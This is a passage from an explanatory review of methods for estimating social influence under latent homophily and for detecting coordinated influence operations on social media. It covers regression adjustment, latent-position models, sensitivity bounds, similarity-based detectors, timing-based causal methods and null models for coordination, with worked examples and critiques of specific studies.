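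The table shows how the estimated sharing rate without exposure changed as Eckles and Bakshy gave the model more information. Exposed users shared about 130 links per 100,000 opportunities in every row.

| What the analysis adjusts for | Estimated shares per 100,000 without exposure | Relative risk | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6 | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | 5.8 | 22 | 231% |
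| These plus general Facebook activity | 6.5 | 20.0 | 195% |
| These plus past sharing from 3,703 other sites | 11.2 | 11.6 | 71% |
| Age, gender, activity and past sharing from the same site | 14.9 | 8.8 | 29% |
| All 3,719 measures | 17.5 | 7.4 | under 10% |
| Randomised experiment | 19.2 | 6.8 | |

Adjusting for age, gender and general activity, which many studies have data on, removed less than half of the excess. Adjusting for how many links a person had shared from the same site in the previous six months removed far more of it than any of those variables did. With all the variables included, the estimate was 7.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one.

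This is the best evidence that observational studies of influence can work. Shalizi and Thomas's proof still applies, since nothing in the records guarantees that past sharing captures the relevant tastes, though in this case it nearly did. A researcher without the experiment would have seen only a series of falling estimates, and could not have told whether 7.4 was close to the truth or whether another thousand variables would have lowered it to 3.

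It also helped that the true effect was so large. If friends' posts had had no effect, and each comparison group had understated the rate of unprompted sharing by the same proportion as it did here, the naive analysis would have reported a relative risk of about 4.2. Adjusting for general activity and same-site sharing would have given 1.3, and adjusting for the full set of measures 1.1. The error left after adjustment hardly matters next to a sevenfold effect, but many claimed effects of influence are smaller. The Framingham study's main estimate for a named friend, for instance, was a 57 percent increase in the chance of obesity. Eckles and Bakshy point out that obesity develops over a long period and through many behaviours, so their results don't show how large the bias in Framingham was.

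### Why new behaviours are the hard case

The good result came mostly from well-known sites. Eckles and Bakshy divided the sites into five groups by how many users had shared from them in the six months before the experiment. For the least popular fifth, all the observational estimates were similarly biased, whatever the adjustment. The most popular tenth accounted for over 58 percent of exposures, so it dominated the overall average.

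When a site is new, the most useful variable in the table, past sharing from that site, is zero for everyone, so it can't distinguish interested people from uninterested ones. Past sharing from other sites can partly make up for this, but it was a weaker substitute even in the overall average.

Influence campaigns are often new in this way, with freshly registered websites, hashtags that nobody used a month earlier, and accounts with no history. The 77 accounts that appeared the day after Evo Morales resigned had no earlier posts to adjust for. A researcher who applied the Facebook method to a campaign in its first week would probably get an estimate closer to the naive one than to the experimental one, and the many variables used in the adjustment might make it look more trustworthy than it was.

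Older accounts pose a different problem. If an operator has had fifty accounts share links from one site for six months, their history of sharing that site reflects the operator's orders. Adjusting for that history makes sense for measuring how much the accounts influence one another, because it removes a trait they have in common. But it removes the operator's effect along with any innocent preference for the site, so a low estimate of influence after the adjustment isn't evidence that the accounts are independent.

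### Matching users on their tastes

Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan made an earlier attempt in 2009, without an experiment to compare their results with. They studied how an online service spread among users of an instant-messaging network. According to Shalizi and Thomas, they used 46 personal and network characteristics to pair each user who had a contact on the service with a similar user who had none, and treated the difference in adoption between them as the effect of influence.

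Aral and colleagues attributed at least half of the observed adoptions to homophily, according to *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data*. This share is a minimum because matching can only remove similarity that its 46 variables reflect, so any latent homophily would still count as influence. Their estimate of influence is therefore best read as an upper limit, provided that the leftover similarity makes influence look larger.

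Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, extended the approach using data from GitHub, a website where programmers publish software projects, follow one another and "star" projects they find interesting. For each user who followed someone who had recently starred a project, Easley and colleagues looked for a similar user who followed nobody who had. They compared how many users in each group went on to star the project.

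The estimate depended heavily on how users were matched. With randomly chosen matches, the exposed users were 202 times as likely to star the project. Matching on experience and general activity reduced this ratio to 5.6, and adding the programming languages of the projects each user had starred reduced it to 2.9. The lowest ratio, 2.05 (2.01 to 2.09), came from matching on a short list of tastes that a machine-learning method inferred from each user's past stars.

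Adjusting for more data did not always improve the estimate. When Easley and colleagues matched on the raw list of every project a user had starred, the estimate rose to 18. There were over 850,000 projects and the average user had starred 61, so two people with identical tastes might have hardly any stars in common.

Easley and colleagues treat the lowest estimate as the best because homophily generally inflates apparent influence. This seems right for GitHub, although without an experiment nobody can say how far below 2.05 the true value lies. In a simulation where they knew why each user had acted, the matched users gave only 85 percent of the stars that exposed users would have given without influence. They also had to exclude anyone with fewer than ten earlier stars, because they could not infer newcomers' tastes with this method.

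### Reading hidden traits from the pattern of ties

Both past behaviour and the network itself can give clues about an unrecorded trait. If Joey and Ian are tied, they are probably alike, but the tie alone doesn't reveal what they have in common. Their ties to other people may. If each follows forty climbers and no chess players, a researcher can guess that they climb and compare them with other climbers.

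Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, worked out when this is enough. They suppose that each person i has a hidden position $C_i$, which stands for every trait that affects whom i has ties with. Given everybody's positions, ties form independently of one another. Behaviour follows the equation

$$Y_{i,t+1}=\alpha_0+\alpha_1Y_{i,t}+\beta\sum_j A_{ij}Y_{j,t}+\gamma_1^{T}C_i+\gamma_2^{T}X_i+\varepsilon.$$

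The sum is over what i's contacts did at time t, and β measures their influence. $X_i$ now stands only for lasting traits unrelated to ties, and ε is noise. The researcher can't observe $C_i$, so the method estimates it from the whole network and uses the estimate $\hat C_i$ in the regression.

This works to the extent that the estimated positions leave nothing for friends to have in common. Shalizi and McFowland show that the remaining bias is proportional to

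$$\gamma_1^{T}\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left[C_i,C_j\mid \hat C_i,\hat C_j\right]\gamma_1.$$

The covariance in the middle measures whether the errors in two friends' estimated positions tend to go the same way. The γ₁ on either side measures how strongly position affects behaviour. If the estimates are perfect, the covariance is zero and so is the bias.

They prove that the bias vanishes as the network grows, for two standard models of how networks form. In one, people belong to a fixed number of communities, and the chance of a tie depends only on the two people's communities. The probability of putting even one person in the wrong community is at most about $ne^{-cn}$, where n is the number of people and c depends on how distinct the communities are. If c were 0.05, this bound would be 0.67 for 100 people and less than one in a million for 400. In the other model, people sit at points in a continuous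 space and are more likely to have ties with people nearby. The estimated positions are never exactly right, but their errors shrink fast enough for the bias to vanish.

The trait world in the previous section, where enthusiasts had ties only with enthusiasts, is an easy case. The network would split into two parts, and within each part nobody's posting would predict anybody else's, so the researcher would correctly conclude that there was no influence.

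Shalizi and McFowland acknowledge that their proofs require the network to have formed exactly according to one of the two models. The researcher must know which one, as well as the number of communities or the geometry of the space. Every lasting trait that affects behaviour must either be part of the position or be independent of it. The effects must also be additive, with no interactions.

Social media can easily violate these conditions. Suppose people tend to follow accounts near them on a left-right scale, and accounts run by one operator also follow one another. The hidden trait then has a continuous part (politics) and a discrete part (the operator). Shalizi and McFowland say there is no known way to estimate all of such a mixed trait consistently when it affects both ties and behaviour.

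Their guarantee for communities also assumes that the probability of a tie stays fixed as the network grows, so a person in a network ten times as large would have ten times as many ties. Starck (2026) observes in *Improving control over unobservables with network data* that real networks rarely behave like this. At any given network size, the bias can still be large if position affects behaviour strongly enough. Shalizi and McFowland add that scientists know little about how strong that effect tends to be.

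For coordination, the assumption about noise may be the most troublesome, because an operator's orders change from day to day while an account's position is fixed. If an operator tells Joey's account to post on Monday and Ian's on Tuesday, the order is part of the noise in Ian's equation and is correlated with Joey's post. The regression would show influence even if it estimated both accounts' positions perfectly.

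Researchers have since relaxed some of the other conditions. In *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence*, Um, Sweet and Adhikari (2024) allow for non-additive effects and carry the uncertainty about each person's position through to the final estimate. They used this method to test whether teachers in 14 American elementary schools moved towards the beliefs about mathematics teaching held by the colleagues they went to for advice. Each school had only 13 to 30 staff, so the estimated positions were rough. They found that ignoring hidden similarity could lead to underestimates as well as overestimates of influence, with considerable uncertainty in either case. This weakens the usual argument that an unadjusted figure is at least an upper limit.

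Records of ties also contain mistakes, since people forget friends and datasets miss links. Hayes and Levin (2026), in *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing*, replace the recorded ties with estimates of each pair's tendency to have a tie. They prove that, in large networks of a certain kind, influence that travels along actual ties and influence that depends only on this tendency give equivalent results. This helps when the records are poor, but it also implies that such data can't be used to tell whether people copy the accounts they follow or copy people like themselves.

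Hayes and Levin also warn that researchers can identify some effects in theory but not estimate them. When someone has thousands of contacts, that person's position almost entirely predicts the contacts' average behaviour. Once the regression includes position, hardly any variation is left for estimating influence. As far as they know, their method also cannot handle surveys that cap the number of friends people may name.

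Starck uses ties for a different purpose, to find comparison groups for ordinary treatments. To estimate how parents' involvement affects test scores, for example, Starck compares pupils with their friends, who probably have similar unrecorded ability. The basic version of the method assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which rules out most of what researchers studying contagion want to measure.

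### How strong would the hidden trait have to be?

A researcher can ask how large the bias could be instead of trying to remove it. *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* (Clark, 2026) does this for people observed at two points in time. It starts from the observed risk ratio among connected pairs, which is the probability that i acts if j acted earlier, divided by the probability that i acts if j did not.

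Hidden similarity can distort this ratio only if two things are true. The hidden trait must affect how likely i is to act, and pairs in which j acted must have a different mix of traits from pairs in which j did not. Let a be the probability of acting for the most inclined type divided by that for the least inclined. Let b be the largest factor by which any type is over-represented in one set of pairs compared with another. The distortion is then at most

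$$B(a,b)=\frac{ab}{a+b-1}.$$

If either a or b is 1, so is B, and there is no distortion. Clark calculates B separately for pairs in which j acted and pairs in which j did not, and multiplies the two values to get the bias factor. The true risk ratio is at least the observed risk ratio divided by the bias factor.

In the trait world, the observed risk ratio was 0.68 / 0.32, or about 2.1, although nobody influenced anybody. Enthusiasts were four times as likely to post as the others, so a is 4. Enthusiastic pairs made up half of all pairs but 80 percent of those in which j posted, which gives b = 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and a factor of 1.39. They made up 20 percent of the pairs in which j was silent, which gives b = 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and a factor of 1.82. The product of the two factors is 2.53, and dividing the observed risk ratio by it gives 0.84. Since this is below 1, the data do not establish influence.

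If the researcher had good reason to think that a was at most 1.5 and b at most 1.25, the bias factor would be at most 1.15. The risk ratio would then be at least 1.85, so there would have to be some influence. The arithmetic is sound in both cases, but a and b cannot be estimated from the records because nobody recorded the trait, so the researcher has to justify their values on other grounds.

Clark applied the method to the 2008 bank bailout. The US House of Representatives rejected the bailout on 29 September by 228 votes to 205 and passed an amended version on 3 October by 263 to 171. Fifty-eight members switched from no to yes. Clark looked at members who had voted no the first time, and treated two members as connected if they had previously co-sponsored bills with fewer than ten co-sponsors.

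After adjustment for both members' parties, the probability of switching to yes was 27.3 percent if the colleague had voted yes the first time and 23.7 percent if not, a risk ratio of about 1.15 with a lower 95 percent confidence limit of 1.04. This appears to be evidence that colleagues influenced one another.

But colleagues who work together also tend to have similar ideologies and constituencies. To gauge how strong such hidden similarities might be, Clark measured how strong a hidden similarity party would have been if nobody had recorded it, and used fractions of that strength as a scale.

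| Assumed strength of hidden similarity | Bias factor | Risk ratio after division | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.155 | 1.039 |
| Mild (a quarter of party's) | 1.021 | 1.131 | 1.018 |
| Moderate (half of party's) | 1.071 | 1.079 | 0.971 |
| Strong (equal to party's) | 1.219 | 0.947 | 0.852 |

The conclusion that members influenced one another holds under mild hidden similarity but not under moderate. In the moderate case, the ratio remains above 1, but statistical uncertainty brings its lower limit below 1. Only hidden similarity as strong as party could explain away the estimate itself, and Clark considers similarity that strong very unlikely once the analysis includes party. Whether the conclusion holds depends on whether ideology and constituency pressure are a quarter as strong as party or half as strong, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

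Clark acknowledges that the demonstration has a technical flaw, because its scale comes from the same votes it is meant to test, while the formal result requires choosing the bias factor without looking at them. The calculation also requires the hidden traits to stay fixed over the four days. If something changed between the votes and drew certain groups of colleagues towards yes, the calculation would miss it unless Clark had recorded it.

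This cautious adjustment can miss real influence. Clark simulated networks of 250 people in which the true amount of influence was known. When a hidden trait strongly affected behaviour and nobody influenced anybody, an unadjusted test wrongly found influence 32 percent of the time. Dividing by the bias factor reduced this to zero, but with the same strong trait, the adjusted test detected real influence only 2 percent of the time. The adjusted test detected real influence 29 percent of the time when the trait had a moderate effect and 68 percent when it had none.

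### Ignoring the ties on purpose

All these methods study connected people and then try to repair the damage that comes from selecting on the tie. Shalizi and Thomas suggest a test for contagion that doesn't use the ties at all. It goes as follows:

1. Split all the people at random into two halves.
2. Record what everyone in each half did at each point in time.
3. Try to predict the behaviour of the first half from what the second half did one step earlier, while controlling for what the first half itself did one step earlier.
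4. Repeat with many new random splits and average the results.

If contagion exists, some of it will cross from one half to the other, so the second half's past will help predict the first half's future. If there is only homophily, it won't help, because the tie is a collider and the analysis does not condition on it.

The averaging matters because some splits will have few or no ties between the halves, particularly if they separate two dissimilar communities. Discarding these splits would select on ties again and bring back the original problem. So would collecting the accounts by following links outwards from a few starting points, which is a common way to gather social media data.

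Shalizi and Thomas present the test as a demonstration of what is possible, and they warn that its statistical power, the chance of detecting contagion that really exists, may be very low. For example, if a network of 1,000 accounts with 5,000 follow links is split into halves of 500, there are 250,000 pairs in which someone in the second half might influence someone in the first. On average, only 1,250 of the follow links run that way. The test must therefore detect a signal in half a percent of the pairs, with no information about which pairs those are, and a year of daily records provides only 365 observations of each.

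The test also assumes that people affect one another only through the recorded behaviour. If Ian picks up Joey's love of danger in conversation, without Joey jumping off anything, the test can detect an effect even though Joey's behaviour has none. The test also cannot rule out common causes that reach people at different times, such as news that some people read only in the evening or an operator who staggers the accounts' posts.

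## How do coordination detectors work, and what happened when one claim was retested?

Most researchers who look for influence operations search for accounts that behave too much alike to be unconnected, rather than trying to measure how much one account affects another, as the obesity and link-sharing studies did. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general procedure that many later detectors follow.

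### Three accounts and four posts

The researcher first chooses a trace, the kind of behaviour to compare, such as reposting the same post, sharing the same link, using the same hashtags or writing similar text. A stricter trace counts only reposts made within ten seconds of the original. In this invented example the trace is ordinary reposts, and a 1 means the account reposted the post.

| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 |
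|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Account B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Account C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight of the post | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The weights are there because two accounts that share a rare post are more likely to be connected than two that share a popular one. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) uses the formula

$$\text{weight}_j=\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N}{n_j}\right),$$

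where N is the number of accounts and $n_j$ is the number that shared item j. All three accounts reposted Post 1, so its weight is only ln 2, or 0.69. The differences grow with the data. Among a million accounts, a post that half of them shared has a weight of 1.1, and a post that five of them shared has a weight of 12.2.

The researcher then calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts. This means squaring the weights of the posts the two have in common, adding them up, and dividing by the lengths of the two accounts' lists of weights. (The length is the square root of the sum of the squares.) For A and B it is

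$$\frac{0.69^2+0.92^2}{1.80\times1.15}=0.64.$$

The similarity is 0.27 for B and C and 0.17 for A and C. Two accounts with no reposts in common would score 0, and two with identical reposts would score 1. Dividing by the lengths keeps busy accounts from scoring as similar to everyone.

Finally, the detector drops the weak links and groups the accounts that remain joined. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the link between A and B remains, so the detector reports a cluster of two. Pacheco and colleagues often set the cut-off as a percentage. In a study of reposts about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria, they kept the most similar 0.5 percent of links. A percentage rule keeps some links even in a data set where nobody coordinated, and Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting the clusters by hand.

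### When ordinary users are not independent

The procedure assumes that authentic users are more or less independent of one another, so it treats surprising similarity as evidence of coordination. But rejecting independence still leaves four possible explanations: the users may share a trait, a news source or an operator, or they may be copying their friends.

Activists can coordinate openly. Pacheco and colleagues searched tweets from around the 2018 American midterm elections for accounts that posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The largest cluster on the day they illustrate had 404 accounts, all using an app called Backfire Trump. The app tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever somebody died from gun violence. The detector correctly flagged the accounts as not independent, but their owners had apparently signed up for a public campaign.

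Fans do much the same. Smart, Lambiotte and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Temporal Dependencies from Social Time Series with the Cross-Correlogram*, analysed the 200 most common hashtags in tweets that mentioned Australian places in 2019 and 2020. The second most common belonged to the Korean band BTS, and several others came from campaigns to win fan votes for music awards. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, write that viral trends and memes also align people's behaviour without a plan. A share button on a news site can also produce hundreds of identical messages.

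Giving rare items more weight discounts posts that everyone shares, but a post that circulates only within a fan club of 200 members still has a weight of 8.5 among a million accounts. The club's members look suspicious because their interest is unusual.

The table shows which of the four worlds each step counts against.

| Step | Less likely after this step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Count only ten-second reposts | Copying by hand | Ten seconds is hardly enough to see a friend's repost and repeat it |
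| Give rare items more weight | Big news stories | Posts that nearly everyone shares count for little |
| Calculate cosine similarity | None of the four | It only corrects for how much each account posts |
| Apply a cut-off | None of the four | It removes weak overlaps, many of which arise by chance |
| Extract clusters | None of the four | Enthusiasts, newsletter readers, imitators and hired hands all form groups |

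No step in the detection process provides evidence against the possibility that the accounts behave alike because they share traits. Pacheco and colleagues say that their approach does not establish the intent, authenticity or mechanism behind a cluster. Because intent is so hard to verify, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) recommend combining several kinds of evidence in *Beyond Disinformation*.

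### Reading causes from timing

Some researchers hope that the order and rhythm of posts can show who drives whom. Manchanayaka, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Using Causality to Infer Coordinated Attacks in Social Media*, use convergent cross mapping, a method that ecologists and climate scientists apply to long records. It relies on the idea that an effect carries information about its cause. To test whether account j drives account i, the method works roughly as follows:

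1. Divide time into equal slots and count each account's posts in each slot.
2. Describe every moment by what i did in that slot and a few slots before it.
3. Find other moments at which i's recent activity looked much the same.
4. Use what j did at those moments to guess what j is doing now.
5. Repeat with longer stretches of the record. If the guesses improve and become good enough, conclude that j drives i.

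Manchanayaka and colleagues mark both accounts in such a pair as coordinated. They tested the method on accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that targeted the 2016 American election, and reached an F1 score of up to 75.3 percent. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation) with recall (the share of the operation's accounts that the detector flags).

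A common cause can mislead convergent cross mapping. If the owners of i and j both post when a story breaks, i's activity is a clue to the news and therefore to j's activity. Since the daily records look the same in the news, operator and copying worlds, the method would on average give the same scores in all three.

Cobey and Baskerville (2016) confirmed this problem in *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease* by applying convergent cross mapping to two simulated strains of a pathogen. The original version of the method falsely detected interactions between strains that rose and fell at similar frequencies. Other criteria for inferring causality removed this error, but the method remained sensitive to high levels of noise.

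Researchers in other fields take precautions against mistaking synchrony for influence. *Causal networks of phytoplankton diversity and biomass* describes removing the seasonal cycle from the data, because strong seasons can synchronise variables that don't affect each other. *Reconstructing dynamics of foodborne disease outbreaks in the US cattle market* uses an extended version of the method that checks whether the supposed cause comes before the effect or at the same time. That check helps with accounts that only move in step, but it would not help if their owners read the same news at different times of day.

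Manchanayaka and colleagues cite Cobey and Baskerville's warning but set it aside. They see no reason for regular cycles in users' activity and write that "only major events govern the activity of users". But people sleep at night, which gives their activity a daily cycle, and a major event that affects two users is a common external cause.

In *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media*, Ding, Han and Wang (2026) claim that their newer detector identifies "genuine causal relationships between accounts". It chooses the settings for convergent cross mapping based on what worked before. On the Internet Research Agency data, they report an F1 score of 87.3 percent, against 75.8 percent for the ordinary version. Precision was 85.6 percent, so about one flagged account in seven was a false alarm. As with the earlier work, they give no false-alarm rate for ordinary accounts that react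 to the same event. The scores also measure whether flagged accounts belong to a known operation, not whether one account caused another to post.

Point-process models describe posting as a rate that changes from moment to moment. In the notation of Smart and colleagues, the rate at which account Y posts at time t is

$$\lambda_Y(t)=\lambda_Y^0(t)+\sum_i f(t-t_{x_i}).$$

The first term is Y's baseline rate, and f is the extra activity that follows each of X's posts, made at times $t_{x_i}$. In a self-exciting model, an account's own past posts can also raise its rate. Ding and colleagues describe one such detector, AMDN-HAGE, which jointly estimates hidden groups and the influence between accounts. They report that it found 82.4 percent of the operation's accounts with a precision of 68.9 percent.

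If the baseline leaves out a story that made both accounts busier, the estimate of f can count the story's effect as X's influence on Y. Smart and colleagues simulated two independent processes with the same daily rhythm, one running three hours behind the other, and applied Granger causality, a popular test of whether X's past improves a forecast of Y beyond what Y's own past provides. The test found influence in all 1,000 runs. It found influence in 1 percent of runs without the daily rhythm and in 25 percent of runs with irregular bursts of activity.

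The false-alarm rate fell to about 3 percent when Smart and colleagues compared the timing of the two processes against a baseline with the correct daily cycle. But it was 86 percent when they assumed one peak a day and the true cycle had two. Averaging each hour's activity over many days also worked, because the daily cycle repeated. The same averaging would miss a breaking story, which does not repeat.

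Smart and colleagues' own Australian data show how a shared cause can look directional. Hashtags for *Married at First Sight* tended to precede those for the current affairs programme *Four Corners*, and the delay matched the television schedule, in which the programmes started at 19:30 and 20:30. Smart and colleagues rightly take the match as evidence that the delays are real. But the schedule can explain the delay without viewers of one programme causing viewers of the other to tweet, and Smart and colleagues say that their method does not establish causality.

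### Thirteen states and 197 tests

The dispute over whether governments' influence operations work together shows how much findings of coordination depend on the comparison group. From 2018, Twitter published the activity of accounts it had attributed to state-backed operations. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) combined data from 23 of these operations, covering 84,262 accounts and about 120 million tweets, and looked for accounts linked to one state that had retweeted, quoted, mentioned or replied to accounts linked to another.

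They reported intentional, strategic interaction among thirteen states. Cuban accounts interacted 6,649 times with accounts from other states, and 5,464 of those interactions were with Venezuelan accounts. Many of the Cuban and Venezuelan accounts belonged to self-described teams that promoted their own members. Iranian accounts mostly retweeted Russian ones, including one that posed as an unofficial account of Tennessee Republicans.

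The interactions are few compared with the accounts' total activity. The Cuban accounts' 6,649 interactions make up about 0.14 percent of a set of 4.8 million tweets. Uganda is one of the thirteen states because three accounts interacted with foreign operations five times.

Wang and colleagues also took timing as a sign of a separate strategy, because in seven of the thirteen states cross-border activity peaked more than a year before or after activity within the state's own operation. But much of the cross-border activity concerned events such as the 2016 American election and the 2017 election crisis in Honduras. Events that interested several operations at once could produce separate peaks without any agreement between governments.

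The larger problem is that Wang and colleagues assumed what they wanted to show by stating as a premise that all interactions between state-backed accounts are coordinated. An Iranian operator looking for divisive American material could have retweeted the fake Tennessee account without knowing that Russians ran it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Iran may have been passive in some cases, since Cuban, Venezuelan and Honduran accounts often retweeted an Iranian state-controlled news outlet. They suggest that future work compare these patterns with those of ordinary organisations seeking attention.

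Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*. They used data on 26 campaigns from 16 countries, together with control accounts, which are ordinary accounts that discussed the same topics in the same period. Qatar's operation, for example, had 29 accounts and 19,481 controls. The researchers looked at direct retweets and replies, and at five kinds of similarity (the same retweets, the same links, the same hashtags, retweets within ten seconds, and similar text).

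For the direct interactions, they gave each user i a suspiciousness score towards another country c:

$$\text{suspiciousness}=\frac{r}{R}\times\frac{r}{P}.$$

Here r is the number of times i retweeted (or replied to) users from c, R is i's total number of retweets (or replies), and P is the number of original posts by users from c. If 10 of a user's 100 retweets go to a campaign with 1,000 posts, the score is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If the campaign has 50 posts, the score is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The smaller campaign gives a higher score because a user is less likely to retweet a fifth of a campaign's posts by accident than a hundredth.

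Before Pantè and colleagues used the controls, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates (which Twitter's data combine) seemed to have a relationship with Qatar, and the Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations seemed to behave alike. They then used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares two groups by ranking all their values together, to check whether the operations' scores tended to be higher than the controls'. None of the 197 tests, run across pairs of states and kinds of behaviour, was statistically significant. For Qatar with Egypt and the UAE, the p-value was 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, which means a gap at least that large would appear nearly half the time if the operations and the controls did not differ.

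This seriously weakens the original claim, because Wang and colleagues' two main cases were Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran. Pantè and colleagues had data on all four countries, but neither pair is among the nine comparisons they list as potentially coordinated, in which the operations ranked above the controls. The smallest p-value among the nine is 0.39, for Armenia and Russia retweeting the same posts.

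But the result does not show that the governments acted separately. The retest covers only seven of Wang and colleagues' thirteen states. It omits Serbia, Turkey, Indonesia, Honduras, Saudi Arabia and Uganda, and accounts from those six made 43 percent of the cross-border interactions in the original study. Qatar, which appears in the best-known pair of p-values, was not among the thirteen.

The test compares whole groups, so it could also easily miss a few dozen accounts working together. Wang and colleagues found interactions between 56 of the 526 Cuban accounts and 62 of the 2,261 Venezuelan ones. And governments can share staff, money or talking points without retweeting each other.

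Pantè and colleagues acknowledge that choosing controls by hashtag can produce a group whose conversations are too broad or too narrow. If the controls use a very general hashtag, they may have little in common, and the operation will look coordinated by comparison. If the operation promoted the hashtag itself, the controls may include people it recruited or its own accounts that Twitter missed, and real coordination will look normal.

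Judging by the results, the controls may have differed from the operations in more than coordination. If the two groups were otherwise alike and no states cooperated, the operations should have ranked higher in about half of the 197 tests, and about ten p-values should have fallen below 0.05 by chance. The operations ranked higher in only nine tests, and no p-value fell below 0.05. Ordinary users who shared a hashtag may have had more to do with one another across borders than the operations' accounts did, in which case cooperation would have had to be quite strong to be detected.

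### What detectors can do

Researchers have a reasonable case for these detectors. Twitter attributed the accounts in the labelled operations to governments, and a detector that flags many of them while leaving most controls unflagged provides useful information, even though the labels may be biased. A platform looking for accounts to investigate can tolerate some false alarms.

Several traces together also give stronger evidence than one. Mannocci and colleagues note that compound actions, such as sharing the same link with the same hashtag, are less likely to coincide by chance. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) shows that combining M independent traces of equal strength divides the detection threshold by √M, so four traces would halve it. But a fan club's reposts, links and hashtags all follow from the same interest, so adding traces also makes the club easier to detect.

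A detector that combines several kinds of trace may still rely on only a few of them. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) describes a network that merges five kinds of similarity, but hashtags, URLs and images contributed no connections between accounts once weak connections were removed. The clusters came only from reposts and similar wording.

Repeated matches in accounts' behaviour are good evidence against chance. Pacheco and colleagues looked for cryptocurrency scams by comparing the half-hour periods in which accounts posted, and ignored accounts with fewer than eight posts. If two people each post once a day in a random half hour, the chance that they match on eight days in a row is about 1 in 28 trillion. But two people who post during the same television programme every evening will match every time without coordinating.

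The strongest evidence comes from traces that ordinary people have little reason to leave. Pacheco and colleagues found 23 accounts that took the same Twitter handle within five days, and a group of six that passed seven handles around, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. A news story or shared taste would not easily explain this. *Attentional DoS* (2026) mentions research that separated organised campaigns from real trends by looking for accounts that posted in unison and deleted the posts immediately. Operators who avoid these habits are much harder to distinguish from a fan club or a group of activists.

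## When can a coordinated group be told from chance?

Detectors can report clusters even when nobody coordinated. To know what would appear by chance, a researcher needs a null model, which describes how accounts would behave without coordination.

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Letizia Iannucci, Antonis Matakos and Mikko Kivelä work out how large and how synchronised a group must be before a test can find it, and check their theory against 26 influence operations that Twitter had identified.

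### From timestamps to scores

Many detectors count two actions as simultaneous if they fall within a fixed time window, and the results depend heavily on the window's length. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested windows from ten seconds to a day on reposts from 14 operations. In the operation run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, clusters made up mostly of operation accounts appeared in over 80 percent of windows, even short ones. In the Armenian operation and one of the Venezuelan ones, such clusters almost never appeared in short windows. Longer windows detected slower operations but also included more ordinary users. A researcher facing a new operation doesn't know which window suits it.

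Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä avoid the window by measuring gaps. Say that account A reposts something at 12:00 and account B reposts it at 12:02, a gap of two minutes. (If the accounts act on the item several times, the method takes each action, finds the other account's next one, and averages the gaps.) The researcher then makes 100 artificial versions of the record by redrawing the times from a null model, and counts the versions in which the average gap is at least as short as the real one. If that count is r, the p-value is

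$$p=\frac{r+1}{101}.$$

With r = 2, p is about 0.03. If A and B share several items, Fisher's method combines the p-values by multiplying them and finding how often chance alone would give a product that small. Suppose A and B also reposted a second post, with a p-value of 10/101. The product is 0.0029. By chance, two independent p-values would have a product that small about 2 percent of the time, so the combined p-value is about 0.02.

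The pair's score is

$$Y=-\ln p-1,$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. A p-value of 0.02 gives a score of 2.9, a p-value of 0.37 gives about 0, and a p-value of 1 gives −1. If the null model is right, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely for a pair that isn't coordinating. The average of −ln p is then exactly 1, which is why the formula subtracts 1. Such pairs have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

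The scores for all pairs form a matrix with one row and one column for each of n accounts. If k of the accounts coordinate, the pairs among them have a higher average score, μ, which Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä call the signal strength. Under the distribution they assume, a μ of 1 means that about 22 percent of the group's pairs have p-values below 0.05, compared with 5 percent of other pairs. If the researcher knew the k accounts and listed them first, their pairs would form a block of generally higher scores in one corner of the matrix. In practice the rows are in no useful order, and the researcher has to find the block. Statisticians call this the planted submatrix problem and had already solved much of it.

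### Four versions of chance

Whether a coordinated group can be told from chance depends on how the null model redraws the times of actions. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä compare four null models that all preserve who acted on what.

- The uniform-modality model spreads actions evenly between the first and last action of that kind in the data. (A modality is a trace, such as reposting or using a hashtag.) Two people who both post in the evenings will look somewhat synchronised, because the model has no evenings.
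- The uniform-account model does the same within each account's own active period.
- The account-activity model keeps the date of each action and redraws the hour from the account's usual hours on that day of the week. Being online at the same time of day is no longer suspicious. Reacting quickly to the same new post still is.
- The item-virality model redraws the times from the moments at which anyone in the data acted on the same item. If most reposts of an announcement came in its first ten minutes, two reposts a minute apart are unremarkable.

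None of the four accounts for both people's habits and an item's popularity. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä suggest that future work could combine them, but warn that a combined model might treat real coordination as normal too. *Multiscale Analysis of Spreading in a Large Communication Network* (2011) had already observed that timed network data contain many kinds of correlation, so no single null model can serve every purpose.

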